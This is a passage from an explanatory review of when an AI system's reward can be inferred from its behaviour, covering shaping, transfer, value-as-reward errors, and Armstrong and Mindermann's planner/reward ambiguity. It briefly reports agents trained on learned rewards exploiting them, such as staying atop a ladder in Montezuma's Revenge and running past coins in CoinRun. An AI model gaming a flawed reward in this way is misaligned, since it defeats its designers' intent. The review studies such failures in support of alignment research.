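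Skalse and colleagues find that errors are similarly informative when people compare two courses of behaviour. If someone errs more often when the two are close in reward, their choices reveal the size of the gap, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If the 38% came from a faulty motor and not from soft-optimal choice, the formula would still give 0.5, but that number would not measure anything about the reward.

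### When the ambiguity is harmless

An engineer who wants a policy for the same building, with the same discount rate, can use any of the rewards that fit. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A reward inferred correctly from a noisy system therefore ranks every policy correctly in that environment. If the observer knows all the optimal actions, a reward inferred from a perfect optimiser at least has the right optimal policies.

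This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to know what the system is pursuing. The original and shaped rewards predict the same movements, but they give opposite impressions of whether the robot's objective favours leaving B.

They also stop predicting the same movements if the discount rate changes. At γ = 0.1, the original reward still sends the robot to B. Switching from A is worth about 0.11 and staying there about 0.01, while in B, staying is worth about 1.11 and leaving about 1.01. Now keep the four shaped rewards from the table and apply the same discount rate:

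- In A, staying for ever is worth 0, and switching is worth −1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.7.
- In B, leaving is worth 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 3, and staying for one more step is worth 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3.

The robot now leaves B and stays in A. The deposit on entering B was calculated for γ = 0.5, and at γ = 0.1 the later refund no longer makes up for it.

For this shaped reward, the reversal happens at any discount rate below 1/3. A potential larger in magnitude moves the turning point closer to 0.5, so with Φ(B) = −50 the robot would abandon B even at γ = 0.49. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Whenever the system's actions affect where it goes, and for any policy, some pair of rewards that both fit that policy will be at distance 1 after any change of discount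 rate, however small.

### Moving to a new environment

Many people infer a reward because they want to use it in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a copied policy is tied to the environment it came from, while a reward can in principle carry over to another.

Potential shaping does not prevent this if the discount rate stays the same and the reward depends on the whole transition, including the next state. The potentials cancel along every path, whatever the probabilities of the paths. Redistribution does prevent it, because it preserves an average that depends on those probabilities.

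The robot described earlier slips on one switch in ten. If the inferred reward for switching from A is 100 for a success and −900 for a slip, the average is 0, so this reward fits the robot's behaviour as well as the designer's does. If wheel wear raises the slip rate to 11%, the average becomes 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 900 = −10. The robot would then stay in A for ever if it followed the inferred reward, but would still switch to B if it followed the designer's.

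The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. For any true reward, training environment and new environment, we can choose any average reward for each state and action where the two environments differ. Some reward will have those averages in the new environment and fit the training environment exactly as well as the true reward does.

The proof is short. For a given state and action, the unknowns are the rewards for each possible next state. They must satisfy two linear equations, one fixing their average under the old probabilities and one fixing it under the new. For the robot, with u for a success and w for a slip, these are

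0.9u + 0.1w = 0

0.89u + 0.11w = −10

and the solution is u = 100, w = −900. Two different sets of probabilities can never be multiples of each other, since both add up to 1, so the equations always have a solution.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

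The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, the theorem no longer applies because there is nothing to redistribute, but transfer can still fail. The shaped rewards for the two-room robot can be written as a function of room and action: 0 for staying in A, −1 for trying to switch, 2 for staying in B and 3 for trying to leave. Suppose the door now works only 40% of the time. Under the designer's reward, the robot should keep trying to get into B. Under the shaped reward, it does better to stay in A, because it receives −1 for every attempt to switch, even a failed one. The original shaping formula would have given 0 for a failed attempt. The door always worked in the old building, so nobody could tell from the robot's behaviour there which version was right.

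These worst-case results prove that a misleading reward fits the data, but not that a method would return it. A method biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return 100 and −900. However, that bias comes from the method's designer, not the behaviour, so the reward will transfer well only if the bias happens to suit the system.

### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an ordinary case to show why the reward behind a choice matters. An AI assistant watches a person called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

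An assistant that gets this wrong is confusing reward with value. Vegetables have a high value for Alice if they lead to good health, even if eating them brings no reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues show how costly this confusion can be, using an environment with three states:

- a common state, with reward 0
- an intermediate state, with reward −1
- a goal state, with a large reward M

From the common state, an attempt to move to the intermediate state succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the system can stay or move to the goal, which leads back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, without discounting.

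With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy keeps moving. An average circuit spends 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, and earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. The intermediate state's value is nearly as high as the goal's because it is only one step away.

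Suppose a system treats these values as rewards. It collects 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state but only about 2.1 per step by making full circuits, so it stays in that state for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

A much smaller error has the same effect. If the other two rewards are correct, a reward above 1.25 for the intermediate state keeps the system there. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward mixes in any fixed proportion of value, however small, the system will get stuck once M is large enough and ε small enough.

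Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it does not encourage the system to stay in an intermediate state. Without discounting, it adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, which is zero if the system stays where it is. The system receives a bonus on entering the intermediate state and loses it over the rest of the circuit. Treating value as reward gives the bonus again at every step the system stays there, so the resulting reward leads to different behaviour even in the original environment.

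This mistake can arise in a common way of learning rewards, which is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The reward is then fitted on the assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. If they also consider where the clip leaves the system, they will prefer one that ends near the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant when the clips are single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

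Mistaking an action's advantage for its reward would be safe, at least in theory. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the amount by which the action falls short of the best available. It equals the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the original reward shaped with the value function as its potential, so the optimal policies stay the same. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and co-workers in which systems trained on learned approximations of the advantage performed poorly.

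Something like the three-state example has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and co-workers trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback, and one climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. It needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward, while staying at the top of the ladder kept producing reward. Marklund and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned reward included some of the value of being near the key, though their proof that such a mixture leads to the worst possible outcome covers only the three-state example. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window without catching the suspect. It sometimes jumped and missed, which may mean that the learned reward also gave credit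 for near misses. Marklund and colleagues regard that as a separate fault.

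## What extra evidence or assumptions make the reward recoverable?

Potential shaping leaves a system's behaviour unchanged in its own environment, so no record of behaviour there can rule it out. To learn more, an observer has to watch the system under different conditions, watch it learn, or assume something about the reward. Each remedy below assumes a known behavioural model, so none helps an observer who is unsure how the system chooses. Most also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which rules out redistributing reward across next states.

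### Changing the environment

A psychologist who wants to know why a mouse always runs to the same corner of a maze can move the walls. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who repeatedly changes the environment of a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state. They divide the ambiguity about the reward into two parts.

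No experiment can remove representational ambiguity, which consists of the added constants and changes of scale described earlier, along with the constant reward that fits any behaviour.

Observing the agent in the right environment resolves experimental ambiguity. In one example, an agent takes a shortest route to square x, and square y lies on some of the shortest routes. This behaviour doesn't show whether the agent values y. When new walls put x at least eleven steps away and y within four, the agent goes to y, so it must value y.

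An experimenter who can set the transitions freely needs very few experiments:

1. Pair up the states and let the system choose, within each pair, which state to stay in for ever. Drop the losers and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in a similar way.
2. Call the worst state's reward 0 and the best state's reward 1. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
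3. Adjust α until the system is indifferent. The reward for that state is then 1 − α.

Suppose the robot's building has a third room, C, and A is the worst room and B the best. If the robot in C takes the gamble at α = 0.5 but refuses it at α = 0.75, the reward for C lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further experiment halves the range, so ten are enough to find the reward to within a thousandth. The experimenter can test all the rooms at once, so 1,000 rooms would take about 30 experiments.

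Few experimenters have this much control. For those with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They prove that the number of experiments this needs exceeds that of the best possible plan by only a logarithmic factor. They tested the rule in simulated 10 × 10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimated reward that was wrong by more than 5 in some square. Choosing further mazes by their rule identified the rewards effectively.

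These experiments work only if the system replans in each environment. Suppose an experimenter swaps the robot's controls, so that "stay" changes rooms and "switch" does nothing. A planner that prefers B and knows about the swap still goes to B. The robot with only two lines of code, "if in A, switch; if in B, stay", ends up in A and remains there, so a preference for B no longer explains its behaviour. An observer who treats it as a perfect optimiser would infer opposite preferences from the two sets of controls, so only equal rewards for the rooms fit its behaviour under both, as with the patrolling robot.

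### Two discount rates

A noisy system's choices also depend on how much better one action is than another, so two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that a soft-optimal policy and its value function together determine the reward:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′)

The policy alone does not constrain V. But if the observer also knows the system's policy for the same reward under a different discount rate or different transition probabilities, the two versions of this equation must agree. Cao and colleagues prove that this fixes the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ in the right way.

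For the two-room robot, two different discount rates always suffice. Suppose that two rewards both produce the observed policies at rates γ₁ and γ₂. The difference between the rewards must then be a shaping term at each rate, perhaps with different potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. For every move from s to s′,

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)

1. Compare the two moves that end in B, one starting in A and the other in B. The terms for the next room cancel, which leaves Φ₁(B) − Φ₁(A) = Φ₂(B) − Φ₂(A). Call this difference d.
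2. Compare the two moves that start in A, one ending in A and the other in B. Now the terms for the starting room cancel, which leaves γ₁d = γ₂d.
3. The rates are different, so d = 0. Each potential is therefore the same in both rooms, the shaping term is the same for every move, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

An observer can also calculate the reward directly. Under the designer's reward, a soft-optimal robot chooses B 62.2% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 52.5% of the time at γ = 0.1, whichever room it is in. Because the odds are the same in both rooms, the reward must consist of a constant, an extra amount u for steps that end in B, and an extra amount v for steps that begin there. The logarithm of the odds of choosing B is then u + γv. The two policies give

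u + 0.5v = 0.5

u + 0.1v = 0.1

so v = 1 and u = 0, as the designer intended. The shaped reward from the previous section has u = −1 and v = 3. It satisfies the first equation but not the second, because at γ = 0.1 a robot with that reward would choose B only 33% of the time.

If the two rates are close together, the observer needs far more data. Estimating v with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,200 choices at each rate when the rates are 0.5 and 0.1, but about 8.5 million when they are 0.5 and 0.49. Cao and colleagues warn of this problem in general terms, because in practice an observer has to estimate both the policies and the transition probabilities.

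It may also be hard to get a second discount rate. An engineer can change the rate in a planner that takes it as a setting, but a trained network may need a second training run. The new network might then pursue something different, while the theorem requires the reward to be the same at both rates.

A deadline can serve the same purpose. Suppose the robot knows that it will make only two moves. Its last choice cannot affect any later reward, so that choice depends only on the immediate reward for each move. Under the designer's reward, the robot is equally likely to choose either room on its last move, which gives u = 0. On its first move from A, it chooses B 62.2% of the time, which gives 0.5v = 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for tasks of fixed length, assuming that the reward does not change over time. Their result requires that the actions differ enough in their effects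 and that the observer sees what the system does in every state just before the deadline.

### When two settings are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether the settings differ in the right way. With n states, the two value functions contain 2n unknowns. The coefficients of the equations linking these unknowns form a matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix (the number of independent equations) is 2n − 1.

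If only the discount rate changes, the test is simpler. Take the table of transition probabilities for one action, subtract the table for each other action, and stack the results. The rank must be n − 1. For the robot, staying minus switching gives

| | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −1 |
| From B | −1 | 1 |

The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the rank is 1, as required for two rooms. If the two buttons had the same effect, every entry would be 0 and the test would fail. The test can mislead when the transition tables are estimated from data, because a tiny error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case. They also show how to adapt the test to a reward built from a list of features, where a shorter list makes the reward easier to identify.

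Some ambiguity remains however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the robot's state includes whether it is raining outside. An extra reward of 5 in wet weather would not change the robot's behaviour at any discount rate or in any building, because the robot cannot affect the weather. The ambiguity would affect predictions only if the robot later gained some control over the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when part of the state changes independently of the rest of the state and the system's actions. They also give conditions under which any reward that fits two known environments will produce the right policy in a third, even though the true reward remains unknown.

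### One known reward in every state

Economists usually have only one environment to study, so they choose one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume its reward is known. For Harold Zurcher's buses, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's proof that, with this assumption, a soft-optimal policy determines every other reward exactly.

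1. For the anchor action, the formula that Cao and colleagues start from becomes V(s) = known reward + γ × expected V(s′) − log π(anchor | s).
2. The only unknown in this equation is V. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −log π(anchor | s) as an extra reward. Because of discounting, it has exactly one solution.
3. Once V is known, the same formula gives the reward for every other action.

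For the robot at γ = 0.5, suppose the observer knows that staying in A earns 0 and leaving B earns 1. The robot takes each of these actions 37.8% of the time, and −log 0.378 is about 0.974. Then V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × V(A) + 0.974, so V(A) is about 1.948. V(B) = 1 + 0.5 × V(A) + 0.974, or about 2.948. The reward for switching from A is therefore −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 0, and the same calculation gives a reward of 1 for staying in B.

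If every state has an exit that ends the process with a known reward of 0, the calculation is even shorter, because V(s) = −log π(exit | s). A state therefore has a higher value when the system is less likely to exit from it.

But the observer cannot tell from the behaviour whether the anchor is right. If the observer wrongly assumes that leaving B also earns 0, both rooms have a value of 1.948, and the method gives a reward of 0.5 for any move that ends in B and 0 for any other move. This reward reproduces the robot's policy perfectly, but at γ = 0.1 it predicts that the robot will still choose B 62% of the time, when the true figure is 52.5%. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which behaviour the model can explain. But predictions under new conditions depend on whether the anchor is correct, so it needs evidence from outside the behaviour.

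### Rewards that depend only on the state

The observer can also assume that the reward depends on where the system is and not on what it does there. In the robot example, this means u = 0. A single policy at γ = 0.5 then gives 0.5v = 0.5, so v = 1, and the observer needs neither a second discount rate nor an anchor.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. If the reward depends only on the current room, a soft-optimal robot must choose B equally often from A and from B, because both rooms offer the same two destinations. If the robot chose B 62% of the time from A and 90% from B, the assumption would be false. Equal frequencies would not confirm the assumption, because a robot that earned 0.5 for every move ending in B would also choose B 62% of the time from both rooms. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the robot earned 1 for being in B.

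The environment must also allow enough comparisons between states. Two states are linked if the system can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The two rooms are linked because the robot can reach either from A. But the condition fails for a robot that has to alternate between the east and west wings of a building, choosing only which room to visit in each. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every reward in the east wing and subtracting 2 from every reward in the west wing would not change its behaviour. The robot never chooses between the wings, so its choices cannot show which it prefers.

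Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, tries to separate the reward from the shaping term automatically. It trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or the imitator. It calculates a score for each step,

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

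and estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the imitator's policy. The function g is meant to become the reward and h the shaping potential. The imitator then learns to produce steps that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

If training succeeds completely, the discriminator cannot tell the two apart and gives every step a probability of one half. Then exp(f) = π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. As Kang points out, an observer could have found this by simply copying the policy. For g to be the reward, four conditions must hold:

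- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The demonstrations cover all the states, and chains of links connect them.
- Training reaches the exact solution.

The proof compares the score with the true reward r. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the action probability is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Let Δ be h − V. Setting the two expressions equal gives

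g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every possible move. The left-hand side does not depend on the next state, so Δ must be the same in any two states that the system can reach from s. Following the links makes Δ constant everywhere, so g differs from r only by a constant.

Each condition is necessary for this argument. If g can depend on the action, a change in g can offset any change in h. If the environment is random, the score varies with the state the system happens to reach but the action probability does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Later versions replace h(s′) with its average, which can restore the match. Even then, the reward is ambiguous unless the actions lead to sufficiently different mixtures of next states. If the links form several separate groups, the constant may differ between groups. If training stops early, the score partly reflects the imitator's remaining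 mistakes.

### Watching a system learn

While a system is still learning, the changes in its policy also depend on the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who has a learner's successive policies and looks for a reward that explains each update.

The small learner with two actions and equal logits chooses each action half the time. If it had finished learning, an observer would conclude that the two rewards were equal. But suppose it is still learning, and an average policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of action 1 to 51.25%. The step changes the gap between the logits by 0.05 × (r₁ − r₂), and the new probability corresponds to a gap of 0.05, so r₁ − r₂ = 1. After long training, the learner would almost always choose action 1, and its policy would show little more than that r₁ was larger. The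 observer needs to know the learning rate, because doubling the reward and halving the rate would produce the same update.

Successive policies do not necessarily rule out potential shaping. Shaping changes the return of every path from a given starting state by the same amount, so it has no effect on an exact policy gradient. It can affect a temporal-difference learner, depending on the learner's initial value estimates. If the robot's estimates start at 0, its first step from A to B has a multiplier of 0 under the designer's reward but −1 under the shaped one, so under the shaped reward it would at first learn to avoid B. If its estimate for B had started at 2, the multiplier under the shaped reward would be −1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 0, and every later update would also match those under the designer's reward. To rule out the shaped reward, the observer must know where the estimates started.

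Some recent work requires less knowledge of the reward or the learner. An earlier method assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead represents the reward with a neural network, trained on policies that it reconstructs from a few trajectories at different points in learning. This worked on simple motion-planning problems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears, or that its behaviour settles into a noisy optimum. Its example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like, so treating their first choices as settled preferences would misrepresent what they like.

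Exploration is especially informative in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. There is only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant to the reward. A player who already knew the payoffs would always choose the best option, and an observer would learn nothing about how much worse the others were. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) uses the choices a player makes while searching for the best option to estimate the payoffs.

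One common type of player adds a bonus to its estimate of each option's payoff and picks the option with the highest total. In a standard version, the bonus after t rounds is √(2 log t / n) for an option tried n times. The totals stay roughly equal, so an option tried less often, which has a larger bonus, must have a lower estimated payoff. With two options and 10,000 rounds, an option tried 200 times is about 0.26 worse than the other, and one tried 1,000 times is about 0.09 worse.

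Guo and colleagues prove that the player's efficiency trades off against the observer's accuracy, because a player that explores less leaves less evidence about the options it rejects. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) notes that the observer's error falls quickly only if the player explores more than it needs to. It therefore tries to recover the player's own changing estimates of the gaps between options instead. These estimates can be wrong, since a player that had bad luck with an option early on may underrate it, and an observer who never sees the payoffs cannot tell. But the player's choices depend on its estimates and not on the true payoffs, so an observer needs the estimates to explain those choices.

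For a system that has already stopped learning, evidence of this kind exists only if someone recorded its earlier behaviour or saved earlier versions.

### Limited and imperfect demonstrations

Most of the identification results above assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, but with a limited number of demonstrations the observer can only estimate it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of features and prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations. In deterministic environments where the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

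The result requires that every change in the weights changes behaviour, so the choice of features must already have removed the ambiguity. It also measures error by its effect on behaviour, so a combination of weights with little effect may remain poorly known. If no reward of the assumed form explains the demonstrator, there are no true weights to recover, but the guarantee still holds in the sense that the estimates approach the best-fitting weights.

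Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do not need a list of features. Of all the rewards that fit the policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square over the steps that the demonstrator takes. For the soft-optimal robot at γ = 0.5, the result is:

| Move | Designer's reward | Smallest reward that fits |
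|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.37 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 0.03 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.23 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | −0.17 |

With more data, the estimate approaches the values in the right-hand column, not the designer's reward. Belomestny and colleagues state that their criterion selects one representative and does not remove the ambiguity. Their error bounds also show how much data is needed without a short list of features. For moderately smooth rewards (smoothness 2 in their notation), halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data if one number describes the state, but about 11 times as much if ten numbers do.

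Demonstrators may also be imperfect in ways that noise does not describe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. Suppose a robot starts in A and patrols between the rooms, and its return is known to fall short by at most 0.1. If B has the higher reward and γ = 0.5, the shortfall is a third of the difference between the two rewards, so B can be worth at most 0.3 more than A. Each demonstrator adds such a constraint, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy them all.

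Several poor demonstrators can therefore be enough if their strengths differ. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the policy that is best under the true reward fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

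They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A constant reward still satisfies every constraint, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume to be much worse. They also need to know the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, which an observer may not know. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, while one that is too loose leaves many wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the resulting reward performs.

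## What if the system does not choose in the way the method assumes?

Every method described so far relies on a behavioural model, and an observer who uses the wrong one will mistake the system's errors for preferences. People misjudge risks, put things off and forget what they know, and a trained network may also behave in odd ways. This section first considers what behaviour could reveal to an observer with no behavioural model, and then how much a slightly wrong model matters.

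Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model, which they call the planner, as a second unknown. The observer knows the environment and the system's exact policy π, and looks for a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π. Watching the system in more environments helped when the planner was known, but it does not help here, because a planner of this kind can return whatever the system does in each one.

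A helper acting on the system's behalf could therefore do great harm. A policy's regret under a reward is how far its return falls short of the best possible. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Everitt and co-workers proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

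The reason is that reversing the sign of a reward turns its worst policy into its best. If R is the reward with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst returns, then the amounts by which a policy falls short of the best return under R and under −R add up to M, so one of them must be at least M/2.

For the two-room robot, starting in A with γ = 0.5 and rewards between −1 and 1, M is 4. If a helper chooses the robot's moves by a fixed rule for each room, the worst case is also 4. Choosing each move by a coin toss lowers the worst case to 2.5.

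### Degenerate pairs for the two-room robot

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that anyone can build from a policy without understanding it. The table shows these three for the robot that goes to B and stays there. It then shows the designer's reward paired with a perfect optimiser, and the same pair with both signs reversed.

| Planner | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
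|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: always returns "switch in A, stay in B" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Optimiser: seeks the highest long-run return | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-optimiser: seeks the lowest long-run return | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All five pairs predict the same movements, but they imply different ways to help the robot. If the optimiser pair is right, carrying the robot from A to B saves it a step. If the indifferent pair is right, nothing anyone does matters to the robot. If the greedy pair is right, the robot already gets everything it wants, because it wants only to do what it does. If the anti-optimiser pair is right, the robot is pursuing the worst possible outcome with perfect efficiency, and an engineer who wanted to help would lock it in A.

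### Does simplicity exclude them?

Most people would dismiss the degenerate pairs as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument that this does not help goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair compatible with the policy.
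2. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add a few more instructions to build a degenerate pair from the policy. For the greedy pair, the reward is 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and the planner is a loop that picks the action with the highest reward.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so the intended pair and its opposite have similar lengths.

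Whether the steps above take only a few instructions depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which those steps are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

Penalising slow programs, another way to measure simplicity, does not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Nor does it exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the reward's source code and take a shortcut. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

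### Could the intended pair still be the simplest?

None of this proves that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Suppose a robot works in a building with a million rooms and always heads for room 417. A list of its actions would have a million entries. Given a map, "take the shortest route to room 417" is one line, so the shortest program for the policy probably consists of a planner and a reward. A degenerate pair would have to include that line plus the instructions that disguise it, so it would be slightly longer.

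Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people are not like this robot, because a reasonable account of a person has to specify how biased they are in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of their preferences would have to include how much stronger, and why. It would also involve choices that behaviour does not settle. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational. People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the reasonable pair is far from the simplest, but they label this a conjecture.

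Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might be to run the person's actual planner on their actual reward. Kokotajlo doubted this but thought the argument did not rule it out. Kokotajlo also compared the problem to physics, where laws and initial conditions together produce the history of the universe. Degenerate pairs are possible there too, such as laws that list everything that happens, whatever the initial conditions. If the argument worked, it would seem to undermine the use of simplicity in physics.

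Armstrong agreed that this half of the argument has weaker formal support, but defended it. The intended pair determines both the policy and a detailed record of where the person falls short of their own goals. A program for the pair must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that produces both. That is longer than a program for the policy alone, unless there is a simple way to derive the record of biases from the policy. Armstrong also thought the comparison with physics failed. Physicists with unlimited data and computing power could solve their problem, but an observer who could predict every human action would still have to divide the behaviour into preferences and mistakes.

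Kokotajlo answered that the argument about biases is circular, and this seems right. If the shortest program for the policy contains the intended pair, the biases can be extracted from that program with little extra code. "Find the shortest program" is a short instruction, though nobody could carry it out for a human being. The failure so far to find a simple route from behaviour to biases is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. A commenter defended Armstrong's side differently, arguing that if many pairs have similar lengths, the correct one is unlikely to be the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that a search for simplicity does not pick at random, and that adding a modification to a correct theory usually makes it longer.

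Trained networks give a particular reason to doubt that the simplest pair of planner and reward is the right one. The shortest description of a network's policy may be its training code, training environment and random seed, which together can be far shorter than a list of its weights. The training code counts as a planner because it turns a reward function into a policy, and that reward function is the training signal. The simplest pair for the CoinRun agent might therefore include a reward for reaching the coin, even though the agent runs past coins.

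The reversed-sign problem does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the intended pair is the simplest and its opposite is ten bits longer. An observer who halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit would consider the opposite about 1,000 times less likely. But that ten-bit difference comes from the programming language, and no behaviour could confirm or correct it.

The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner, for example that the system is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot justify them. They also give an example where looking inside the system would help. Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and Alice calls. She may want money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his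 confident manner, that he will win. An algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50% suggests she wants money, while one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50% suggests she wants to flatter him. This inference only works if the labels in the algorithm mean what they appear to mean.

### One false belief

Ordinary mistakes can reverse a preference just as completely. Suppose a robot plans perfectly and gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in A, but wrongly believes that its "stay" and "switch" buttons are swapped. In A it wants to remain, so it presses "switch" and goes to B. In B it wants to leave, so it presses "stay" and remains there. It has the same policy as a robot with correct beliefs and a reward in B.

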